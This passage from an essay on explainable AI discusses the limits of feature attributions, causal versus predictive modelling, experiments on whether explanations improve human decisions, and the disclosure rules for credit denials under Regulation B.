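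A post hoc explanation may describe a black box wrongly. Replacing the black box with an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, removes that risk, but even a correct description of a model may not identify the causes of the disease.

Attributions can even give a high score to an input that has no association with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, although the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their example

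glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 percent of patients are diabetic. Suppose the reading is 140. After an average breakfast, with a carbohydrate value of 60, a patient without diabetes would be expected to have a reading of 109 and a diabetic 149, so the chance of diabetes is about 94 percent. After a huge breakfast, with a value of 110, the expected readings are 129 and 169, and the chance is less than 1 percent.

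An accurate model therefore lowers its estimate as breakfast gets bigger, and carbohydrates get a negative attribution. The doctor would reason the same way, since a big breakfast helps explain the high reading and leaves less for diabetes to explain. But breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this example, and diabetics eat the same breakfasts as everyone else. An input that is useful only because it helps interpret another is called a suppressor.

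People can also make the opposite error and assume that a variable with a low importance score is unrelated to the outcome. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) used a simulated task with nine variables to show that a variable can score low even when it is highly correlated with the outcome. In the invented numbers above, smoking scored near zero even though it was associated with the disease, but that association was weak. Vowels concludes that people should treat these scores as information about the model only. A researcher who wants to know whether two things are associated can compare them directly, without training a model.

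Some researchers have tried to repair the Shapley value by adding causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe propose calculating what we can learn from an input when somebody sets the other inputs by intervention. A glucose reading set by hand would give no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for the possibility that changing one input changes another, so smoking could get credit for the hypertension it causes.

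Both methods require someone to supply the causal relationships among the inputs first. Martin and Haufe also assume that there are no hidden confounders, so a hospital that did not record diabetes could not rely on their method to correct the score for insulin. Carriero and colleagues note that a full causal diagram is rarely available for medical prediction models with many inputs.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

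In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli distinguished between using a statistical model to describe, to predict and to explain. Carriero and colleagues illustrate these purposes with medical examples. Researchers who report which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer are describing. A doctor who estimates a patient's ten-year risk of fatal heart disease is predicting. Someone who asks how that risk would change if the patient stopped smoking wants an explanation, which here means a causal effect.

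People who want to explain also work differently from people who want to predict. According to the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), explanatory modelling begins with a theory and causal hypotheses, and researchers then decide how to measure what the hypotheses are about. A predictive model can be any method that produces predictions.

Carriero and colleagues conclude that "explainable AI" mostly produces descriptions. The scores for the kidney model summarize patterns the model learned from the hospital's patients, though the name "explainable AI" encourages people to expect more than description.

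Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against using a model built for prediction to explain something without considering what its builders gave up to improve its predictions. They often bias such models deliberately. A penalty on large weights, for example, improves predictions by making individual weights less accurate. Models trained on the same data can also predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations. Suppose a clinic measures blood pressure with two machines that always agree. A model with weights of 2 and 0 on the two readings makes the same predictions as one with weights of 0 and 2, so accuracy cannot show which reading matters.

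Validation can't establish the direction of causation either. *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (Loftus, 2024) compares three cases: X causes Y, Y causes X, or some Z causes both. A model that predicts Y from X may be equally accurate in all three, but changing X would change Y only in the first. Causal models rest on stronger assumptions than predictive models and can be used to answer more questions, but they can also fail in more ways. If an experiment changes X and Y stays the same, the result refutes the claim that X causes Y but doesn't refute the predictive model.

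Loftus thinks this gives researchers a bad incentive. Referees can attack every assumption of a causal model, so authors publish a predictive one and let readers draw the causal conclusion. Surveys of medical journals suggest that authors often go further and make recommendations themselves. Loftus cites one of observational studies published in four leading journals in 2010. Authors recommended a medical practice in 56 percent of the studies, and called for a randomized trial to confirm the result in only 14 percent of those. Most of that research did not involve machine learning, so SHAP did not create the habit, but it gives researchers another kind of result to interpret causally.

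In one study of gangrenous cholecystitis, a severe inflammation of the gallbladder in which tissue dies, SHAP rated low blood potassium or sodium as an important predictor. Low levels were present in 87.7 percent of patients with the condition and 48.1 percent of the others. The review *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* warns against calling this a new risk factor "discovered" by AI. The sickest patients might have low levels because of how sick they are, their treatment, or when the hospital took the blood.

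### Four claims that people confuse

Nearly 50 researchers signed a broader attack on the field, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They argue that explanation methods confuse correlation with causation and also confuse the model with the world. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Explanations of the model | Explanations of the world |
|---|---|---|
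| **Causal relationships** | Correctly identifying what causes the model's output | Correctly identifying what causes the model's output, but wrongly implying that it causes the real outcome |
| **Correlational relationships** | Wrongly presenting a correlation within the model as causal | Presenting a correlation in the model as an explanation of the real outcome |

The kidney model illustrates the top row. Changing the insulin entry from "no" to "yes" does raise the predicted risk, but insulin does not damage the kidneys. For the bottom left, Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation of a criminal justice model which suggested that the model depended on race. The model probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Anyone who then concluded that race makes people reoffend would have moved to the bottom right.

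Only the top-left case is free of error, but the table leaves out correlational statements about the world, which can also be harmless. For example, "Patients on insulin have kidney disease more often" is true in the simulated hospital. It could help a doctor decide whom to test, as long as nobody treats it as advice about insulin.

Afroogh and colleagues anticipate the reply that explainable AI was only ever meant to explain models. They ask why, in that case, its supporters offer it to doctors as a reason to trust a system. That is a fair question to ask anyone selling software, but a doctor can benefit from knowing how a model works without learning anything about disease. For instance, the doctor might learn that the model relies on a test their hospital seldom orders.

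Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field verify and certify AI systems, so that users can rely on the certificate. Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which makes the same point as London's comparison with aspirin. The proposal is aimed at post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, and they still see a place for interpretable models and for tools that help developers find mistakes.

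The kidney model would probably earn, and deserve, a certificate for use in that hospital. The certificate would not establish whether a patient should stop taking insulin, but giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The exception for developers matters because explanations can reveal faults that a test score does not show. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* reports that a model for predicting hypertension gave high scores to some blood pressure drugs. Some of the patients apparently already had hypertension, but their records lacked the diagnosis. When the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922, so anyone who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the faulty version.

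### Whether explainable AI is causality in disguise

One of the people who signed that attack, Amir-Hossein Karimi of the University of Waterloo, has a different remedy. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have ignored the standard that would settle the matter, which is the true causal model of the system. Karimi sorts the demands people make into six questions:

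1. What accounts for the distribution of the data?
2. Which underlying factors produced the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal parts work?
5. Why did the model make this decision about this case?
6. Why would the decision have been different if the input had been different?

An answer counts as accurate and complete if it agrees exactly with what the true structural causal model implies. The sufficiency theorem states that anyone who has this model can answer all six questions. It assumes that causes do not run in circles, that there are no unmeasured confounders, and that the influences from outside the model are well defined. The necessity theorem states that anyone who has a different model will get at least one of the six wrong. For this Karimi assumes that the questions can tell any two causal models apart:

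if M ≠ M′, then Q(M) ≠ Q(M′) for at least one question Q

Here M and M′ are causal models and Q(M) is the answer that M gives. The proof of necessity then amounts to this:

1. The correct answer to each question is the one the true model gives.
2. Every other model gives a different answer to at least one question.
3. So every other model gives at least one incorrect answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but they already contain it. The same is true of sufficiency, since the true model must agree with itself. Someone who thinks a good explanation should help a customer contest a decision, or fit on a page, would reject the definition, and the theorems would give them no reason to accept it.

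Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor theoretically possible. Researchers rarely have that classifier either, but they can try to approximate it. The comparison is a good defence of the definition as a goal, but it isn't evidence for the claim in the paper's title that people who ask for explanations are asking about causes.

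The claim of necessity is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns all six questions together and few people need answers to all six. According to Karimi's own appendix, two causal models with different arrows can fit the same data and give the same answers to the first two questions. Someone who asks only those two could use the wrong model and never notice.

The larger difficulty is that "the true causal model" can mean a model of the world or a model of the program. Karimi defines it as the model of whatever process generated the data, which for the kidney data would include smoking, age and diabetes. But complete knowledge of kidneys would not reveal what XGBoost had learned from 20,000 patients. Answering the third and fourth questions requires a causal model of the program. Elsewhere in the paper, Karimi assigns those questions to "the model's SCM" (its structural causal model)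 and the first two to the world's.

The proof blurs this distinction. Karimi warns that a hidden variable might affect both a model's inputs and its outputs, or that the output might cause the input. These are serious problems for someone studying what causes kidney disease, but not for someone studying a program they can run, because they can change one input, hold the others fixed and see what comes out. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true characteristics from the numbers typed into the computer. The typed numbers cause the output, and that is the only causal fact needed to measure their influence on it. Researchers who experiment on the inside of a neural network can rely on the same fact.

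Karimi is right that questions about a machine-learning model are causal, but developers already have the causal model they need to answer them, which is the program itself. The program may be too large to understand, but its causal relationships are not hidden the way the causes of a disease are.

Karimi's argument is much stronger for people who want to act on an explanation. Suppose a lender's score is an applicant's income in thousands plus 10 points for a university degree, and applicants need 60. Someone without a degree who earns 45,000 scores 45. If they listed a degree on the application and changed nothing else, they would score 55 and still be refused. But if they earned a degree and then found a job paying 53,000, they would score 63 and get the loan. To predict this, the applicant has to know how education affects income, which isn't in the lender's program. Whether the degree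 would make them more likely to repay is a further causal question about the world.

Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for finding patterns, biases and anomalies. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue for causal methods in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, but they also accept that statistical methods may be enough when developers pursue a single goal, such as fairness on a fixed dataset. They think causal knowledge becomes necessary when a model must satisfy several goals at once.

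### Models built to find causes

Some philosophers think that machine learning can provide causal explanations. Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can gain understanding from a model whose inner workings they cannot see, as long as good evidence links the model to what it represents. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have criticized this view at length, and Buijsman agrees with them in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*.

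Buijsman examines a case described by Helen Meskhidze, in which cosmologists trained a neural network called PkANN to imitate simulations of how matter spreads through the universe. The network's results are within 1 percent of the simulations' and take far less computation. Meskhidze thinks the network can help explain why matter in our universe is distributed as it is, by pointing to the right values of the cosmological parameters. Buijsman replies that the physics in the original simulations provides the explanation, and the network just finds the numbers faster. This seems right, and it is a problem for Sullivan's view too. If scientists already have strong evidence for how a model's inputs produce the outcome, they could use that evidence to explain the outcome without the model.

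Buijsman is more optimistic about machine learning designed for causal questions. One technique, double machine learning, estimates the effect θ of a treatment T on an outcome Y when other variables X affect both:

Y = θT + g(X) + error

T = m(X) + error

Double machine learning uses one model to predict the treatment from X and another to predict the outcome from X. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and checks whether the remainders are correlated. In the village where people danced for rain, the models would use the season to predict dancing and rain. Within each season, rain was equally common with and without a dance, so the remainders would be uncorrelated and the estimated effect of dancing, θ, would correctly be zero.

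Researchers have used the technique to study how chemical dispersants affect the breakdown of spilled oil, and found that dispersants slowed it in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. A model that only predicted how much oil would remain could not have established this by itself.

But the technique works only if someone knows which variables to put in X and has recorded them. An analyst who overlooked the season would get the wrong answer about dancing, and the hospital with no record of diabetes could get the wrong answer about insulin. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) warns medical researchers that these methods can produce misleading results when their assumptions fail, and recommends using them to generate causal hypotheses.

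Buijsman also describes several algorithms for working out the causal diagram itself. With only two variables, tests of statistical independence cannot show which one causes the other. Other methods always return a complete diagram, but it may be wrong. One of them, which uses neural networks to score competing diagrams, found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and drew it backwards in 35. In 95 runs, it drew another arrow that did not exist. Karimi would like explanations to become a form of approximate causal discovery, and these figures suggest how rough the approximation can be.

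Buijsman also considers extracting a causal diagram from an ordinary predictive model. A diagram extracted from the pneumonia model would show asthma preventing death, so Buijsman treats such diagrams as hypotheses for scientists to test by intervention. Attributions are useful in the same way, because a surprising score can lead researchers to an experiment they would not otherwise have thought of, though they can't use the score to predict the result.

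### Which confusions do damage

Describing a model in ordinary causal language does no harm by itself. A doctor who tells a patient "your insulin prescription raised your predicted risk" is saying something true about a program. Buijsman hesitates to call this causation, because software is an abstract object and only the machine running it can cause anything, but ignoring that distinction won't harm any patient. Using "predictor" and "warning sign" interchangeably is also mostly harmless when the only decision is whom to test.

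These scores can do harm when someone uses them to decide which inputs to change. A high score could lead a patient to stop taking insulin, but a low score can be just as harmful. A health service that saw smoking at the bottom of the list might cut its programme to help people quit, although in the invented numbers quitting would prevent nearly a third of smokers' kidney disease.

Judging a model by known causes can also do harm. A doctor who saw that the kidney model treated age as protective might insist on removing age, which would make the predictions worse. The pneumonia researchers had good reason to worry about asthma, but that pattern was dangerous because of the plan to send patients home. A strange attribution is a reason to ask which people the data came from and how people will use the prediction.

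The kidney model's accuracy depends on where people use it. In the hospital, it correctly predicts a lower risk for older patients. If a family doctor used the same model on everyone in the town, it would tend to rate older people as safer than younger ones, even though older people are twice as likely to have the disease.

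## What experiments show about giving people intuitive explanations

The family doctor would not notice the kidney model's mistake over age from the risk scores alone, but might with an explanation. More generally, supporters of explainable AI expect people who can see a model's reasons to make better decisions, catch its errors and trust it only when they should. Researchers have tested these expectations on thousands of people, and the results are mostly disappointing, with some exceptions.

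### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first, some participants had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight inputs. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the rest had a black box. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked.

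People who could see the two weights were better than anyone else at guessing what the model would predict, so by the standard of simulatability they understood it best. But they didn't use it any better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done well to copy its prices. Yet the estimates of people with the clear two-input model differed from the model's prices about as much as those of people with the eight-input black box.

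The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for how odd it is to have three bathrooms with one bedroom, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad price than those with a black box did, even though the weights gave them the means to work out what had gone wrong.

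Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

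### Agreement and accuracy

Many early studies reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was better at the task than the people it helped. In one study, people tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

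In a study like that, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share p of cases. Explanations make people more likely to follow it by an amount a when it is right, and by an amount b when it is wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

p × a − (1 − p) × b

If explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong, a and b are both 10. With an AI that is right 87 percent of the time, people's accuracy then rises by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10, or 7.4 points, even though they are no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

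Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was only about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one type of explanation used LIME to highlight the most influential words. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the recommendation and the confidence score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88 percent.

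Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law school questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figure. Replacing LIME's highlighting with passages that one of the researchers had picked made no significant difference.

With the book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent even when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the AI less readily after seeing a few of them.

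### Clinicians and a biased model

Crowd workers reading beer reviews have little expertise and little at stake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) instead tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time.

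All the clinicians then got predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' 73 percent accuracy without AI. With the biased model, the heatmaps seem to have recovered about 2 percentage points of accuracy, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless against bias, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

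One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, reports that the heatmaps in such cases highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians knew enough medicine to reject bone density as a reason, but they may not have realized that the model was using it, because a heatmap shows where a network found something but not what it found. A bright patch over a rib could mean that the network had detected weak bones or something in the lung behind them.

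### Factory workers and radiologists

The best results for explanations come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faultless and defective products, was 96.3 percent for workers with heatmaps and 88.6 percent for those without. The AI alone scored 95.6 percent, and nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds an image, no longer than the others.

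In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, a task close to their normal work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, a large gain for specialists.

The two gains came about differently. Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6 percent, against 93.5 without) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9 percent, against 86.4). Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct predictions (82.1 percent, against 72.4) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8 percent, against 57.7). For the radiologists, a is 9.7 and b is 6.9 in the formula above, so heatmaps improve accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 42 percent of the time. The radiologists therefore benefited even though they caught fewer mistakes, but they might not have with a model as bad as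 Jabbour's biased one.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the workers could check the heatmap. They had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could see whether a component was missing. It is harder to settle what a shadow on a lung is by looking again. In the factory, the heatmap served more as a suggestion of where to look than as a reason to believe the AI.

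### What newer trials and meta-analyses add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but that gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves. They did better than people who had the predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with predictions alone about 52.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no difference.

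Even this benefit may be overstated. It was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output. People may like an explanation that doesn't help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above LIME's for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review also describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5 percent when explanations were added, but the second gain was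 not significant.

Fluent written explanations have done no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote arguments for another system's predictions. People relied on the predictions more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, and their accuracy did not improve on average.

A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects, had a similar outcome. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes how 156 volunteer screeners and 72 experts assessed 48 proposals on global health. Some got GPT-4's recommendations to pass or reject a proposal, some got the recommendations with a written rationale, and some got no AI help. The title of that early paper suggested that rationales helped. But according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*,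 by 2026 the researchers had found that recommendations alone improved decisions, while rationales made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

Other results are positive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations reduced people's mistakes about radiology reports, even when the AI was wrong, because they prompted readers to monitor their own thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Haag's average could therefore combine large benefits in some settings with harm in others.

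Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that people given explanations may work better with an AI when they also learn whether their answers were right. They reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session and got no feedback on their answers. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the pair did better by 0.3, though the 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

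This makes sense, since someone who learns the outcomes can notice that the AI tends to fail when it gives a certain kind of reason. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told their participants after every answer whether it was right. Their human-AI teams beat both people and AI working alone, as Berger and colleagues would predict, but they did just as well without explanations.

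Feedback might also teach people to do the task better themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites Gajos and Mamykina's earlier finding that people did not get better at making decisions after seeing an AI's recommendations and explanations, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning. The paper reports more success with explanations written to address the mistakes people were likely to make.

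### Why a plausible reason persuades

An explanation can reassure people without containing any information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* describes an experiment in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. It also mentions a finding that some explanation methods produce reassuring results for untrained networks.

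People who see an explanation usually can't compare it with what the model computed, so they can judge only whether it sounds right (plausibility), not whether it correctly describes the model (faithfulness). For the network that recognized wolves by the snow, an unfaithful heatmap that highlighted the animal's face would look much better than a faithful one, and would leave users trusting a bad model.

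In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that a doctor might follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's view of the disease, even though the model itself does not. They call this an illusion of understanding.

But plausibility is also the only thing that lets people catch an error. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give an argument for this. Let f(x) be the right answer for case x and g(x) the model's answer. The model is wrong whenever

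f(x) ≠ g(x)

Explanation methods mostly derive their explanations from the model g, so an explanation can teach people about g. To know whether g(x) is wrong, people also need to know something about the correct answer, f(x), which the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a doctor shown a highlighted patch on a prostate scan can judge it only by knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas may be tumours. Chen and colleagues call such knowledge task-specific intuition. They prove within their framework that without it, explanations can improve people's understanding of the model but not their ability to recognize its errors.

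Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they staged the AI's output to control which intuitions participants could bring to the task. Participants agreed with the AI more often when their intuitions about the task were removed, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers caution that the experiments support the theorems only indirectly, and that people's intuitions may be false.

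The argument fits the other results quite well. Participants pricing apartments presumably knew that one bedroom and three bathrooms is a strange layout, but they used this knowledge only when something reminded them of it. Feedback helps because it gives people information about f. For a pattern like breakfast fruit and shoes, where nobody has relevant intuition, explaining the model more clearly cannot show whether the pattern is real. Intuitive explanations are therefore most useful for catching errors in subjects that people already understand, whereas the case for using a black box is often that it can find patterns people don't know about.

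### The "bait and switch"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023), legal scholars Babic and Cohen argue that post hoc explanations do not deliver what people want from them. The bait is the promise that we can understand a black box without giving up any of its accuracy. The switch is that the explanation comes from a second algorithm, while the black box still makes the decision. Babic and Cohen criticize such explanations as not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact.

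A single decision can have many explanations, so whoever supplies them can choose which ones to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. The lender doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

The complaint about sincerity is that a reason that could support a decision may not be the reason that led to it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* gives an example, although it takes the other side. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried that the change would threaten the manager's own position. Lack of money would be a good reason to refuse, but an employee who finds the money will still be refused, so the stated reason is useless for planning. Babic and Cohen think post hoc explanations often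 fail applicants in the same way. They add that people need to know the real reasons for a decision before they can fairly blame or praise anyone for it.

Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models where they are suitable. Such models are sometimes less accurate, and Babic and Cohen would rather have institutions openly accept that loss of accuracy than pretend an explanation has removed it.

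### Whether approximations can still help

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) accepts that these explanations only approximate what a black-box system does. But it argues that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are literally false, and that patients and colleagues rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached a judgement.

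The article claims that explanations can benefit clinicians in three ways. They can help clinicians predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed, as Wang and Yin found in an experiment. They can make clinicians more accurate, and the article cites the radiologists with heatmaps as evidence. They can also help clinicians justify a decision, especially alongside information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail.

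The evidence for greater accuracy is good. But the article attributes the improvement to experts overruling the AI more often when it was wrong, which was true of the factory workers but not the radiologists. The first benefit is also real, though it may not lead to better decisions. People with the two-input apartment model were the best at predicting its output and yet were worse at correcting its mistake on the strange apartment.

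In response to concerns about over-reliance, the article argues that human explanations also make people overconfident, so it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. This seems to overlook that a doctor can question a colleague whose explanation they doubt, but cannot question a heatmap. The article's practical suggestions are better. A hospital could make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or make them wait 30 seconds. The apartment experiments support the first idea, because people who had set their own price beforehand were better at correcting the clear model's errors.

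The same experiments complicate Babic and Cohen's argument. The weights that participants saw were the model itself, not an insincere explanation from a second algorithm, but seeing them still made people worse at catching a big mistake. Replacing a black box with an interpretable model would remove the insincerity but might not reduce over-reliance. Caruana's pneumonia researchers caught the asthma rule by reading their model, but they were developers with time to think and doctors to consult, and they weren't deciding about a patient.

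Much of Babic and Cohen's case still holds, because it concerns people who are subject to decisions as well as people who make them. A heatmap that makes a radiologist a little more accurate is useful even if it only roughly reflects how the model works. But an explanation has failed, however reasonable it sounds, if it leads an applicant to try to earn more money when that would not have changed the decision.

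### Explanations that contain causal knowledge

Most of these experiments ask people to accept or reject a prediction within a single session. They show how a particular heatmap, set of weights or written argument affects people making that decision, but not whether explanations help developers find faults or customers challenge a refusal. They may also exaggerate how much attention people would give explanations in practice. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acting as loan officers could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. They often chose not to, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating.

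An even larger gap in the experiments is that hardly any gave people explanations with correct information about what causes the outcome. Heatmaps, highlighted words and weights describe the model. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites one study in which "causal explanations" helped participants recognize when an AI was wrong and made them less likely to follow it blindly. This is encouraging, but it is only one result, and a causal explanation of how the AI reached its answer would be quite different from one about the world.

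The usual measure of success would also miss causal misunderstandings. For example, doctors who wrongly blame insulin for kidney disease could choose the wrong treatment while still diagnosing patients just as accurately.

A better experiment could give three groups of doctors the kidney model's predictions. The first group would get only the predictions, the second would also get the attribution scores, and the third would get the scores and a note explaining that insulin scores highly because the records leave out diabetes. The researchers would then ask every doctor which patients to test for kidney disease and which patients, if any, should change their treatment. The note might greatly change the doctors' answers about treatment without changing their answers about testing.

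## What regulators of medicine, aviation and credit mean by explainability

A note explaining why insulin scores so highly would give doctors more than most laws require. An American lender, for example, must tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them, but need not explain why those facts matter. Other rules require an account of how a system uses people's data, evidence that it works, or a person who can overrule it. Lawmakers tend to call all of these transparency or explainability, so a developer cannot tell from either term alone what to supply.

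### A true reason that may make no sense

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by American lenders, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score isn't enough, and the regulation makes no exception for complex models.

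Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its relationship to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The lender does not have to describe how or why the factor hurt the application.

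Regulation B thus requires lenders to disclose factors faithfully, but explicitly doesn't require the reasons to be intuitive. A lender with the sock rule could comply by writing "number of socks per pack" on the notice, and the rule would remain just as nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense. The lender also doesn't have to show that buying a newer car would make anyone more likely to repay. A baffling reason can still help an applicant notice that the lender has the wrong car on file.

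The same regulation requires proof of performance in one case, when a lender's scoring system uses age as a predictive factor. The lender must first validate the system by accepted statistical methods, and must keep revalidating it. Even then, it may not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for their age.

Picking the principal reason is harder than it sounds. The commentary accepts several methods and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pass mark is 60:

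| | Income | Length of residence | Age of car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 17 | 14 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 21 | 19 | 62 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on income (15 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on the car (14 points) when compared with everyone. Either reason would be true and lawful, but neither shows the applicant how to get the loan. Someone who closed the 15-point gap on income would still have only 45 points.

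For a scorecard that adds up points, comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants gives the same result as SHAP when SHAP treats the inputs as independent. American lenders calculated this kind of feature attribution decades before machine-learning researchers gave it that name. A black box whose inputs interact has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a post hoc method to find the reasons. An explanation like the one Steve got from LIME would comply only if the factors it named actually led to the refusal.

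### How the company used the customer's data

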